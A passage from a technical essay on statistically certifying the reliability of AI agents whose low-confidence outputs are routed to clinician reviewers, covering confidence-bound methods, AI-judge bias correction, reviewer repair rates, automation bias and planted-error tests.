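The worst pair in that search has accepted outputs correct 91% of the time and clinicians correct only 53% of the time, even though such clinicians would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of resolving 18 or more cases out of 20. The method still allows this pair because it ranks results only by their estimate of R. A result with 238 correct outputs and 15 correct reviews ranks slightly above the observed one, so it counts towards the pair's probability even though its review record is much worse. A different ranking might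 give a higher limit, but a hospital that tried several rankings and kept the highest limit would have to divide the error allowance among them.

### What studies of AI judges found

The closest studied parallel to an estimated review rate is the accuracy of an AI judge, which researchers estimate from a separate calibration set labelled by people. Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity (how often it accepts a correct answer) and q₀ for its specificity (how often it rejects an incorrect one). The share that the judge marks as correct is then

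p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ and inserting the estimates gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 marks 60% of answers as correct, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5.

Lee and colleagues use the delta method to find the variance of this estimate. With n test answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, it is approximately

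[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

In the example, 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind give a standard error of about 0.052. The raw score of 0.6 has a smaller standard error, 0.015, but it is biased.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge, the corrected intervals had about 95% coverage at all 21 true accuracies tested, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each. Intervals around the raw score had almost no coverage except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The researchers also tested the corrected intervals on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times for each of six models. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, and average interval lengths ranged from 0.18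 to 0.27.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this correction with several alternatives. One of them, prediction-powered inference (PPI), subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers from its raw score. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the judge's scores. The researchers simulated sets of 2,000 answers, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of true accuracy and judge quality. All the corrected methods had coverage near or above the intended 90%, but their precision differed widely. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

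Rogan–Gladen intervals were also much wider than PPI++ intervals on real Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. Over 1,000 random splits, the Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but their average widths were between 0.76 and 0.96, when a win rate can only range from 0 to 1. PPI++ had coverage close to 90% with widths of 0.27 to 0.30. The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was only 0.14 for the weakest judges, so it multiplied errors by about seven.

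Deployment reliability has no such denominator, but the comparison still shows that two methods can account for the same calibration error and differ several-fold in how much they can certify.

Very small calibration sets can make the correction produce impossible estimates. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four language models recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. An AI judge checked the recommendations, and a human annotator labelled 201 of them to measure the judge's errors. Only three of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue, so the judge's specificity for films was estimated from three labels. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four models had negative rates of missing films. Ravikumar called the correction unusable with so few labels and kept the uncorrected rates, 0.6% to 2.7%,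 as the main result.

An analyst who gets a negative rate can at least see that something is wrong. The reliability formula would produce no such sign, because a weighted average of two rates always lies between 0 and 1. If a hospital reviewed three cases and all three succeeded, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability would be 0.885, which looks reasonable. Using two 97.5% bounds instead would give 0.641.

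### Reusing one review study for many systems

A hospital that compares several agents will probably want to use the same review records for all of them. The simple substitution allows this, as long as a_h is the same for every policy. But if those records happen to make the reviewers look better than they are, every claim can be wrong at once.

Suppose the 16 systems in the READY study all used the same 20 reviews, and all 20 happened to succeed even though the clinicians' true success rate was 0.90. A plug-in analysis would raise GLM-5.2's estimated reliability by 0.011, Sonnet 5's by 0.030 and Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 0.068. Testing more systems would not reveal the problem, because all their estimates would be too high.

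For two systems with acceptance shares c₁ and c₂, the shared reviews create a covariance between their estimated reliabilities of

(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)σ_h².

With 20 reviews, the errors for Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code have a correlation of about 0.75, even if the errors from their accepted cases are unrelated. In a direct comparison, part of the shared error cancels, and the rest favours the system that sends more cases to review. If all 20 reviews succeeded, GPT-5.4 would gain about 0.010 on Sonnet 5. A joint bootstrap can include this effect by using the same resampled reviews for every system in each round.

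Whether one shared study is worse than 16 separate ones depends on who is using the results. With a 97.5% review bound, the shared study has at most a 2.5% chance of producing a bound that is too high. With 16 independent studies, the chance that at least one bound is too high could be as large as 33%. A regulator who needs every claim to be right should therefore prefer the shared study. Both designs can produce the same number of wrong bounds on average, but the shared study produces either none or 16, which is a serious drawback for a hospital network that runs many agents and counts on their errors to average out.

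Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the related danger of using one calibration set for two models that the judge does not assess equally well. Fiedler computed the intervals with a joint bootstrap that resampled calibration and test items separately and kept paired test items together. In one comparison, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with shared calibration and Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

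The bootstrap accounted for the limited number of calibration labels, but it could not account for the judge being more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. The judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

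In the milder case of the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in judge quality included zero, so a check for mismatch would not have ruled out sharing calibration data. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler concludes that evaluators should state whether they share calibration data and justify it if they do. The same disclosure would be useful in review studies, because readers might otherwise take 16 certificates for 16 independent pieces of evidence about the reviewers.

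### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on Sonnet 5's actual accepted cases with 18 correct reviews in 20, and on the illustrative samples with no failures. Apart from the method names, the entries were calculated for this example, all with a target of 95%.

| Method | Guarantee | 18 of 20 reviews correct | No failures in either sample | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
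| Two 97.5% bounds | At least 95%, even if the errors are related | 0.756 | 0.940 | Two Beta quantiles and a weighted sum |
| Delta method | Approximate | 0.814 | 1.000 | Standard errors and sample sizes |
| Joint bootstrap | Approximate | 0.812 | 1.000 | Code and the unit of resampling |
| MOVER with Clopper–Pearson limits | Approximate | 0.794 | 0.958 | Two limits, one formula and independence |
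| Bayesian, uniform priors | 95% probability, given the priors | 0.796 | 0.958 | Priors and code |
| Buehler, ranked by estimated R | At least 95% for independent samples | about 0.798 | 0.959 | The ranking and a certified optimisation |

At the 0.76 target, Sonnet 5 fails with the simple substitution and passes with every other method. The hospital therefore has to choose its method, like its threshold, before it sees the results, because otherwise it could turn a failure into a pass by switching methods.

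The delta method and the bootstrap give the highest bounds, but with 20 reviews this is partly because they are not conservative enough. They are reasonable when both samples are large and contain a fair number of failures. MOVER is safer in small samples and almost as easy to compute, so it is a good option for internal decisions that don't need a strict guarantee. A Bayesian analysis suits an organisation that has earlier evidence about its reviewers and is willing to publish the prior.

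Among these methods, only Buehler's construction and the simple substitution guarantee 95% coverage at any sample size. Buehler's limit is about 0.04 higher for Sonnet 5, but an auditor has to accept the ranking, the assumption of independent samples and the software that certifies the optimisation. The simple substitution needs no ranking, and its guarantee holds even if the two errors are related. An auditor can check it in a spreadsheet, and the hospital can apply a published review bound to later policies without rechecking the original records.

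More reviews can make up for much of the precision that the simple method loses. Ten more reviews at the same success rate are enough for Sonnet 5 to pass with two 97.5% bounds. With 180 correct in 200 reviews, the gap between the simple method and the delta method shrinks from 0.058 to 0.021. Most hospitals would find ten more chart reviews easier to arrange than a certified optimisation. Buehler's construction is more attractive when further reviews are very expensive or impossible, for example because the cases are rare.

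## What separate review data can and cannot show

All the methods compared above account for sampling error, such as the chance that reviewers who got 18 of 20 cases right did unusually well on those 20. They can't correct for reviews that measured a different success rate from the one in deployment. If a hospital takes its 20 reviews from routine audits, but its agent routes only its lowest-confidence audits to reviewers, the lower bound of 0.717 applies to the routine audits. Reviewing another 2,000 routine audits would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to the routed ones.

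The bound applies only if the reviewed cases resemble the routed ones in difficulty and in the kinds of mistake the agent makes. The reviewers, the information they have and the time they can spend must also match the deployment. Evaluators must score both sets of results by the same definition of success, using correct reference answers. The sample size in the calculation must be the number of independent observations, which may be far smaller than the number of reviews.

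### Repair and retention

A routed output is already right or wrong before a reviewer sees it. The reviewer succeeds by correcting a wrong output or by leaving a right one right. Write w for the share of routed outputs that are wrong, ρ for the repair rate (how often reviewers turn a wrong output into a correct result) and κ for the retention rate (how often a right output is still right after review). Then

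a_h = w·ρ + (1 − w)·κ.

Suppose reviewers repair 70% of wrong outputs and retain 97% of right ones. If 10% of routed outputs are wrong, a_h is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.943. If half are wrong, a_h is 0.835, although the reviewers are just as good.

The share of wrong outputs among those clinicians review depends on both the agent and the threshold. Sonnet 5 answered about 282 of its 375 qualification cases correctly, so if clinicians reviewed every case, about 25% of the outputs they saw would be wrong. At the rates above, their success rate would be 0.903. The frozen policy sends them only the 111 least confident outputs, of which about 50 (45%) are wrong, and a_h falls to 0.848. A hospital that measured 0.90 on a random sample of all Sonnet 5's audits would therefore overstate a_h for the routed cases by about 0.055. Chatrath and colleagues recognise this by writing the rate as a_h(τ),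 a function of the threshold τ.

A better confidence score would lower a_h further, because more of the routed outputs would be wrong. Reviewers can therefore have a lower success rate in a more reliable deployment.

If reviewers worked from the patient record alone, ρ and κ would be about equal for cases of the same difficulty, and w would hardly matter. ρ and κ differ when reviewers defer to the agent, or when the agent's mistakes fall on cases that are also hard for people.

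Evaluators need reviewers to measure ρ and κ but not w, because the READY procedure scores the agent's output on every qualification case, including the routed ones. With κ at 0.97 and w at the observed 45%, Sonnet 5's break-even rate of 0.677 corresponds to a repair rate of about 32%, and the declared rate of 0.90 corresponds to about 81%. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the break-even repair rate is about 73% if the system was as accurate on the qualification cases as on the development cases.

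The same two rates determine whether review improves on the agent's output. Review helps when repairs outnumber new mistakes, that is, when w·ρ is greater than (1 − w)(1 − κ). With the illustrative rates, this happens if more than about 4% of routed outputs are wrong.

Some evaluations already treat repair as a separate quantity. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the US food-assistance programme, has one parameter for how often an AI system flags a detectable error and another for how often a person corrects a real flagged error. Both are assumed to be 80%. AI-only review brings 17 jurisdictions to the target when the correction rate is 60% and 21 when it is 100%. The result is only as reliable as the assumed rate, but readers can see that it depends on people's ability to correct flagged errors.

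### Reviews by the same person

The binomial calculation treats every review as independent. In practice, a careful clinician does well on most cases and a hurried one misses many of the same things, so reviews by one person are correlated. If each reviewer handles n̄ cases, statisticians divide the number of reviews by the design effect,

1 + (n̄ − 1)·ICC,

where ICC is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two reviews by the same person.

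With 500 reviews by 5 reviewers and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the reviews are equivalent to about 84 independent ones. If 90% of them succeed, the 95% lower bound falls from about 0.875 to about 0.83. Even ordinary differences between reviewers can produce an ICC of 0.05. At an average success rate of 90%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the reviewers' individual rates.

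More reviews by the same five people help very little, because the total can't be worth more than 5 / 0.05 = 100 independent reviews. Fifty reviewers with 10 cases each would also produce 500 reviews, but these would be worth about 345 independent ones.

The hospital needs the correction if it expects staff turnover or plans to use the certificate at another site, because its claim then has to generalise to other reviewers. If the same five clinicians will handle the routed cases in deployment, in the same proportions, the differences between them are not a source of sampling error, so the correction isn't needed.

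Medical imaging has a standard design for this problem, the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers each interpret the same set of images. Because every reader sees every case, analysts can separate differences between readers from differences in case difficulty. With n_r readers and n_c cases, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

σ_r²/n_r + σ_c²/n_c + σ_rc²/(n_r·n_c),

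where σ_r² is the variance between readers, σ_c² the variance between cases, and σ_rc² everything left over, including the tendency of particular readers to struggle with particular cases. Adding cases does nothing to reduce σ_r²/n_r.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used a crossed design of this kind to test an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve experts rated the same 12 videos on 10 criteria, first alone and then with the judge's scores and reasons. The researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling the videos, so the intervals account for variation in the choice of videos but not in the choice of experts. A claim about experts in general would have to account for both.

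Reviewer-level resampling fills this gap with a bootstrap that draws whole reviewers, each with all their reviews, instead of single reviews. A two-way version also draws cases. Five reviewers allow only 126 different resamples, so the bound is unreliable. A simple alternative is to compute each reviewer's success rate and apply a t-interval to the five rates, which also gives about 0.83 in the example. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study, treated its 20 radiology residents as clusters and corrected for their small number.

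### How often people catch wrong outputs

The most detailed recent measurement of a repair rate comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it violated a requirement or failed on an unusual input but still passed the checks participants could run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results, or 39%.

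| Silent-defect tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Round 1 | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Round 2, after seeing their round 1 results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Task with the lowest rate | 8% |
| Task with the highest rate | 75% |

Python programming is very different from clinical auditing, so these rates can't be used as estimates for clinicians. They do suggest that the 32% repair rate required by Sonnet 5's policy is not trivial to reach, since the programmers fell short of it in round 1 and exceeded it in round 2. The rates also vary too much between tasks to rely on one average. If a hospital's agent mostly made mistakes like those in the hardest task, the 39% average would overstate how many of them reviewers repair.

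Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for scoring their results. Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Review time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Better presentation may not raise the repair rate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to collect recipes and 10 of 12 to compare aquarium ticket prices. The researchers then designed an interface showing the task's requirements and the agent's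 assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. Still, a hospital that introduced a similar interface would be wrong to assume that its reviewers' success rate had risen.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. The programming results support the first point, since participants missed most of the silent defects, but participants also caught 28 defects that would otherwise have gone through. A reliability claim can account for imperfect review if the reviewers' success rate is known.

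### Deference to AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. An older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with category suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers scored 82.3% and 45.5%.

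These pairs of figures are in effect retention and repair rates. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the success rate works out to about 0.62 for the inexperienced readers and 0.71 for the very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 0.70, so review by the inexperienced readers would have made the results worse, because they overturned too many correct suggestions and let most of the wrong ones stand.

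A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found both effects. Correct AI advice greatly increased accurate decisions, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the level participants reached without advice. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a concern for routed cases if the agent is unsure because the record is hard to interpret.

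Deference varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point cadets. Participants in both groups made an initial identification and could change it after receiving AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. These rates look low next to the mammogram results, but participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. An auditor can also make an error of omission by failing to look for something the AI did not mention.

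Review can still be valuable when reviewers defer too much to the agent. The meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human–AI combinations with the better of the human or the AI alone. But an organisation with an accept-or-escalate policy needs to know whether reviewing the cases routed to people is better than accepting the agent's output on them. Suppose the agent is right on 55% of these cases, clinicians working alone on 90%, and clinicians reviewing the agent's output on 85%. The combination is worse than the clinicians alone, but review still raises the success rate on these cases by 30 percentage points.

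AI advice can also improve experts' work directly. In the teaching-video study, seeing the AI judge's feedback reduced the experts' average scoring error from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale.

### Rare errors and limited effort

The repair rate may depend on how common errors are. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant in a test that treated participants, not tasks, as the units. Only six people contributed the 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

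If a single correct output can lower people's guard, a long run of them might lower it further. A more accurate agent would then reduce both w and ρ. In the earlier example, a_h rose from 0.835 to 0.943 when w fell from 50% to 10%, assuming ρ stayed at 70%. If ρ fell to 40%, a_h would rise only to 0.913. Review data from the old agent would therefore overstate the new a_h even after the hospital had corrected for the smaller share of wrong outputs.

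Reviewers also have reason to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studies this trade-off with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checks AI-written drafts against company accounts. Each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error loses 10 hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, based on 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups. *Counting the Bandages* states that the test is not direct evidence about people, but human reviewers with a growing queue face the same choice between speed and thoroughness.

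A repair rate therefore applies only to the workload under which it was measured. If a hospital measures the rate in a study that gives clinicians 20 minutes per audit, then allows them 5 minutes in practice, the bound no longer applies to their work.

### Tests with planted errors

To estimate the repair rate, a hospital needs wrong outputs for its clinicians to review, and these may be scarce. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the problem with a stream of 1,000 items: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 containing defects. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

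In a seeded-error test, evaluators plant the errors, so they know where each one is and can include as many as they need. Srivastava similarly calls for testing safeguards under conditions where the AI has already failed. A seeded-error test measures the repair rate for the errors the evaluators chose to plant, under test conditions. It measures a_h only if it also includes correct outputs and weights the two groups by their shares in deployment.

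The choice of planted errors can greatly change a reviewer's measured detection rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, and almost all the AI reviewers' detection rates rose as the errors became more blatant. The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, and the AI systems tested caught between 30 and 71 of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made up only of inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

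These two studies tested AI reviewers, but the same problem affects tests of people. Dong and colleagues planted 26 errors among the AI judge's scores, each at least two points from the original score. They excluded errors that experts could not verify from the video or on which expert opinion was unclear. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score. A randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct output about 77% of the time. The experts would probably have found it harder to distinguish errors from correct outputs if the errors had been less obvious or harder to check.

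A high detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A hospital that plants errors should also record how often its clinicians change correct outputs, which gives it the retention rate.

Reviewers can also catch more errors when they know they are being tested. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong but not that they had planted errors. In the programming study, the repair rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results from the first round, although practice may account for part of the increase. Clinicians who know that this week's queue contains planted errors will probably look harder than they do in an ordinary week. If the test contains many more errors than normal work, they may notice and adjust. In the mammogram study, 30% of the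 later suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than most radiologists would tolerate from a real product.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most empirical work in this field consists of controlled studies that use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures of success, and that this has left the field disconnected from real oversight work.

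A hospital can avoid much of the artificiality by reusing its agent's own mistakes. Sonnet 5 answered about 103 of the 375 development cases incorrectly. The evaluators could take the saved incorrect outputs that the frozen policy would have routed, mix them with correct outputs in the same confidence range, and add a few to the clinicians' normal queue each day. The errors would be real, and the clinicians would see them at roughly the natural rate. Because the cases come from the development set, this wouldn't use any qualification cases.

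### Errors in the reference answers

Every rate so far depends on the evaluators knowing the correct answer. In Ahuja's study of financial workflows, one answer key said that a client met the size thresholds for a regulatory category when the client fell below all of them. As a result, two AI models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake. All four layers of the study's automated checks missed the error, and Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result.

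In a review study, a wrong reference answer can turn a clinician's success into a recorded failure, or the reverse. If the reference is wrong in at most a fraction e of the routed cases, the measured success rate differs from the true rate by at most e. So if b is a lower bound for the measured rate, b − e is a safe lower bound for the true rate. With 90 correct results in 100 reviews, the 97.5% lower bound is 0.824, and allowing for reference errors in 5% of cases reduces it to 0.774.

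This is the worst case, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In Ravikumar's study, the AI judge disagreed with 24 of the 201 human labels (12%). Eight of these disagreements raised the measured rate and 16 lowered it, so together they lowered it by only 4 percentage points.

Cancellation is less likely if the reference answers and the agent share blind spots. AI judges produced most of the reference verdicts behind the READY results. If an agent and the judges misread a record in the same way, the evaluators would record a success for a clinician who deferred to the agent and a failure for a more careful clinician who corrected the mistake.

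In the teaching-video study, the AI judge's average error depended on the choice of reference. The error was 0.55 against the main reference scores, which a researcher set after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary, and 0.85 against a consensus of experts who had not seen the AI's output. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the consensus as the main comparison. A hospital can take the same precaution by having evaluators decide on the correct answer before they see the agent's output or the reviewer's decision.

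### Applying separate data to the routed cases

The most reliable remedy is to draw a random sample of the cases that the frozen policy routes and have the usual reviewers handle them under normal conditions. The lower bound b from these reviews enters the reliability calculation as before. This one bound covers the share of wrong outputs, the repair rate, the retention rate and the difficulty of the cases, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate them separately. The sample has to be random because clinicians who choose their own cases might leave the slow ones until last.

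If the hospital already has reviews of a different mixture of cases, it can divide them into strata, such as ranges of the agent's stated confidence, and reweight. Let π_j be the share of routed cases in stratum j and b_j a lower bound on the success rate there. Then

b = Σ π_j·b_j,

where the error allowances for the separate b_j have to add up to the total allowance for the review data.

Suppose clinicians got 95 of 100 easier audits right and 75 of 100 harder ones. The pooled result is 170 in 200, with a 97.5% lower bound of 0.793. If 90% of the routed cases are harder and the observed rates are the true rates, a_h is only 0.77, so the pooled bound is too high. With an error allowance of 1.25% for each stratum, the lower bounds are about 0.877 for easier cases and 0.640 for harder ones, and reweighting gives 0.10 × 0.877 + 0.90 × 0.640 = 0.664. This bound is valid but very cautious. The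 MOVER calculation gives about 0.68 without a strict guarantee, and moving most of the reviews to the harder stratum would help more.

Right and wrong outputs can also serve as strata, with lower bounds ρ_L on the repair rate and κ_L on the retention rate. Suppose clinicians repaired 35 of 50 wrong outputs and retained 97 of 100 right ones. At an error allowance of 1.25% each, ρ_L is about 0.534 and κ_L about 0.906. For Sonnet 5, 45% of the routed outputs are wrong, so b is about 0.738. Combining b with the 97.5% bound on accepted cases gives a reliability bound of about 0.77, which meets the 0.76 target.

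That calculation treats the 45% as exact. To allow for its uncertainty, the hospital can give each routed case the value ρ_L if the agent's output was wrong and κ_L if it was right, then bound the mean of all 375 case values. Hoeffding's sharper inequality gives a bound of about 0.749, so the policy no longer qualifies. The hospital would then need more reviews or a tighter method for bounding the mean.

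Reweighting only works if every routed case belongs to a stratum that somebody has studied. Suppose a fraction γ of the routed cases is unlike anything in the review data, for example because the hospital has opened a transplant unit since it collected them. The success rate on these cases could be anything from 0 to 1, so without further evidence the hospital can claim only

a_h ≥ (1 − γ)·b.

With 90 successes in 100 reviews and γ at 10%, the bound on a_h falls from 0.824 to 0.742. Sonnet 5 still qualifies, with a reliability bound of about 0.774. It fails when γ is 20%, and the largest γ at which it qualifies is about 15%.

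The fraction γ is usually an estimate too, and the cautious choice is to use its upper bound. Even if none of the 111 routed cases in the qualification set is of an unfamiliar kind, the 95% upper bound on γ is 2.7%. The chance that this bound is wrong also counts toward the total error allowance. The bound applies only to the population that the qualification cases came from, so it doesn't cover cases from a transplant unit that opens next year.

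### When to collect new reviews

Chatrath and colleagues set out which changes to a deployment require new evidence. If only the assumptions change, evaluators recalculate from existing records. If the scoring rules change, they rescore the saved runs, provided the runs contain all the necessary information. If the agent, its environment or the population of cases changes materially, they rerun the agent. Under this scheme, a different assumption about human review requires only a recalculation, but a hospital that has measured its review rate has more to consider.

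| Change | What the hospital should do with its review data |
|---|---|
| Reliability target or cost of a review | Recalculate from the existing data |
| Definition of success | Rescore the saved review results, if they contain enough detail |
| Threshold or mix of cases | Reweight, and review a sample of any kind of case not yet studied |
| Agent, prompt or tools | Measure the repair rate again on the new system's mistakes |
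| Reviewers, interface, instructions or time per case | Review a new sample under the new conditions |

A new version of the agent is easy to overlook because the clinicians and their working conditions stay the same. If the new version no longer makes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

Review performance can also drift without any deliberate change, as queues grow or reviewers come to trust the agent. Srivastava's framework gives evidence an expiry date for similar reasons. A hospital could check for drift by having independent evaluators audit 50 randomly chosen routed cases every quarter. If the original study found 45 successes in 50 and the clinicians' true rate later fell to 75%, they would match that result in less than 1% of audits. But each quarterly bound could be wrong. The hospital would compute eight bounds over two years, and to be 97.5% confident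 that all eight hold, it would have to limit the error allowance for each to about 0.3%.

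## Combining measured, estimated and assumed values in one certification

A hospital that uses separate review data for Sonnet 5 still has to assume something about how well those data carry over to the routed cases. Its claim then combines numbers it measured in the qualification test, numbers it estimated from other records, and numbers it assumed. Write θ for the measured quantities, η for the estimated ones and κ for the assumed ones, so that deployment reliability is some function f(θ, η, κ). (The letters are general here, and κ no longer means the retention rate.)

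In Sonnet 5's case, θ is the accepted-case success rate and η is the clinicians' success rate in the review study. Let κ be the drop in that rate when the same clinicians handle routed cases, which are probably harder. With the acceptance share c fixed, reliability is

f(θ, η, κ) = c·θ + (1 − c)·(η − κ).

| Quantity | How it enters the claim | Error allowance | Effect of more qualification cases or reviews |
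|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, θ | Lower bound from the qualification cases | Yes | More cases tighten the bound |
| Estimated, η | Lower bound from the separate data | Yes, its own | More reviews tighten the bound |
| Assumed, κ | Stated condition, or worst end of a stated range | None | None |

Suppose each lower bound has a 2.5% error allowance. By the union bound, both are correct in at least 95% of samples. When both are correct, f(θ_L, η_L, κ) is a valid lower bound for every value of κ at once, as it was for every declared value of a_h. The hospital can try any number of κ values without adding to the 5% total error allowance. But if the true κ lies outside the stated range, the 95% confidence level no longer applies to the claim.

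The table assumes that a higher θ or η always raises reliability and that a higher κ always lowers it. For a more complicated f, the hospital would have to search for the lowest reliability over the whole confidence region and assumed range.

### A model claim for Sonnet 5

Suppose the clinicians resolved 90 of 100 audits correctly in the review study. The 97.5% lower bounds are 0.787 for the accepted cases and 0.824 for the reviews, so the policy qualifies at 0.76 if

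0.704 × 0.787 + 0.296 × (0.824 − κ) ≥ 0.76,

which holds for any κ up to 0.128. Rounding this down to 12 percentage points, the hospital could write:

> With 95% confidence, Sonnet 5's frozen policy and its clinicians reach the reference verdict in at least 76% of audits like those in the benchmark, provided the clinicians' success rate on routed audits is no more than 12 percentage points below their rate in the review study.

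It could then publish the basis for each part.

| Part of the claim | Basis | Value entered | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs (measured) | 221 of 264 correct | 0.787 | 2.5% |
| Clinicians in the review study (estimated) | 90 of 100 correct | 0.824 | 2.5% |
| Drop on routed cases (assumed) | No data | At most 0.12 | None |
| Share of cases accepted | 264 of 375, treated as exact | 0.704 | None |

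A reader who doubts the 12 points can substitute another figure without changing the rest. A further assumption would use some of the same margin. For example, if up to 5% of the reference answers in the review study might be wrong, the hospital could allow a drop of only about 7.8 points.

The READY record has no obvious place for the second row, because Chatrath and colleagues list a_h with the declared assumptions, separately from the measured case results. A hospital that estimated a_h from 100 reviews should also record the counts, the source of the cases and the confidence level. Otherwise, a later reader could mistake the estimate for a declared value.

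Assumptions are easiest to miss when the rest of a certificate is rigorous. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person marks an AI system's most frequent answer as right or wrong on 50 to 100 questions. The resulting guarantee needs no assumption about the system's biases. But the person's marks define which answers are right, so a hospital using the procedure would be assuming a marking error rate of zero.

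### Why an assumed range is not a confidence interval

Suppose the hospital has no review data, and its medical director says that a_h is between 0.80 and 0.95. No sampling procedure produced this range, so unlike a confidence interval, it has no error rate. It also doesn't imply that the midpoint, 0.875, is more likely than 0.80.

If the hospital uses the bottom of the range, Sonnet 5's 95% lower bound is about 0.797. An analyst who mistook the range for a 95% confidence interval would convert its width into a standard error of 0.038, combine that with the sampling error from the accepted cases, and get a higher bound of about 0.816. But if clinicians succeed on 80% of routed cases, which the director's statement allows, this higher bound has coverage of less than 75%. Combining errors by adding their squares only makes sense if they vary independently from sample to sample, and an error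 in an assumed value is the same in every sample.

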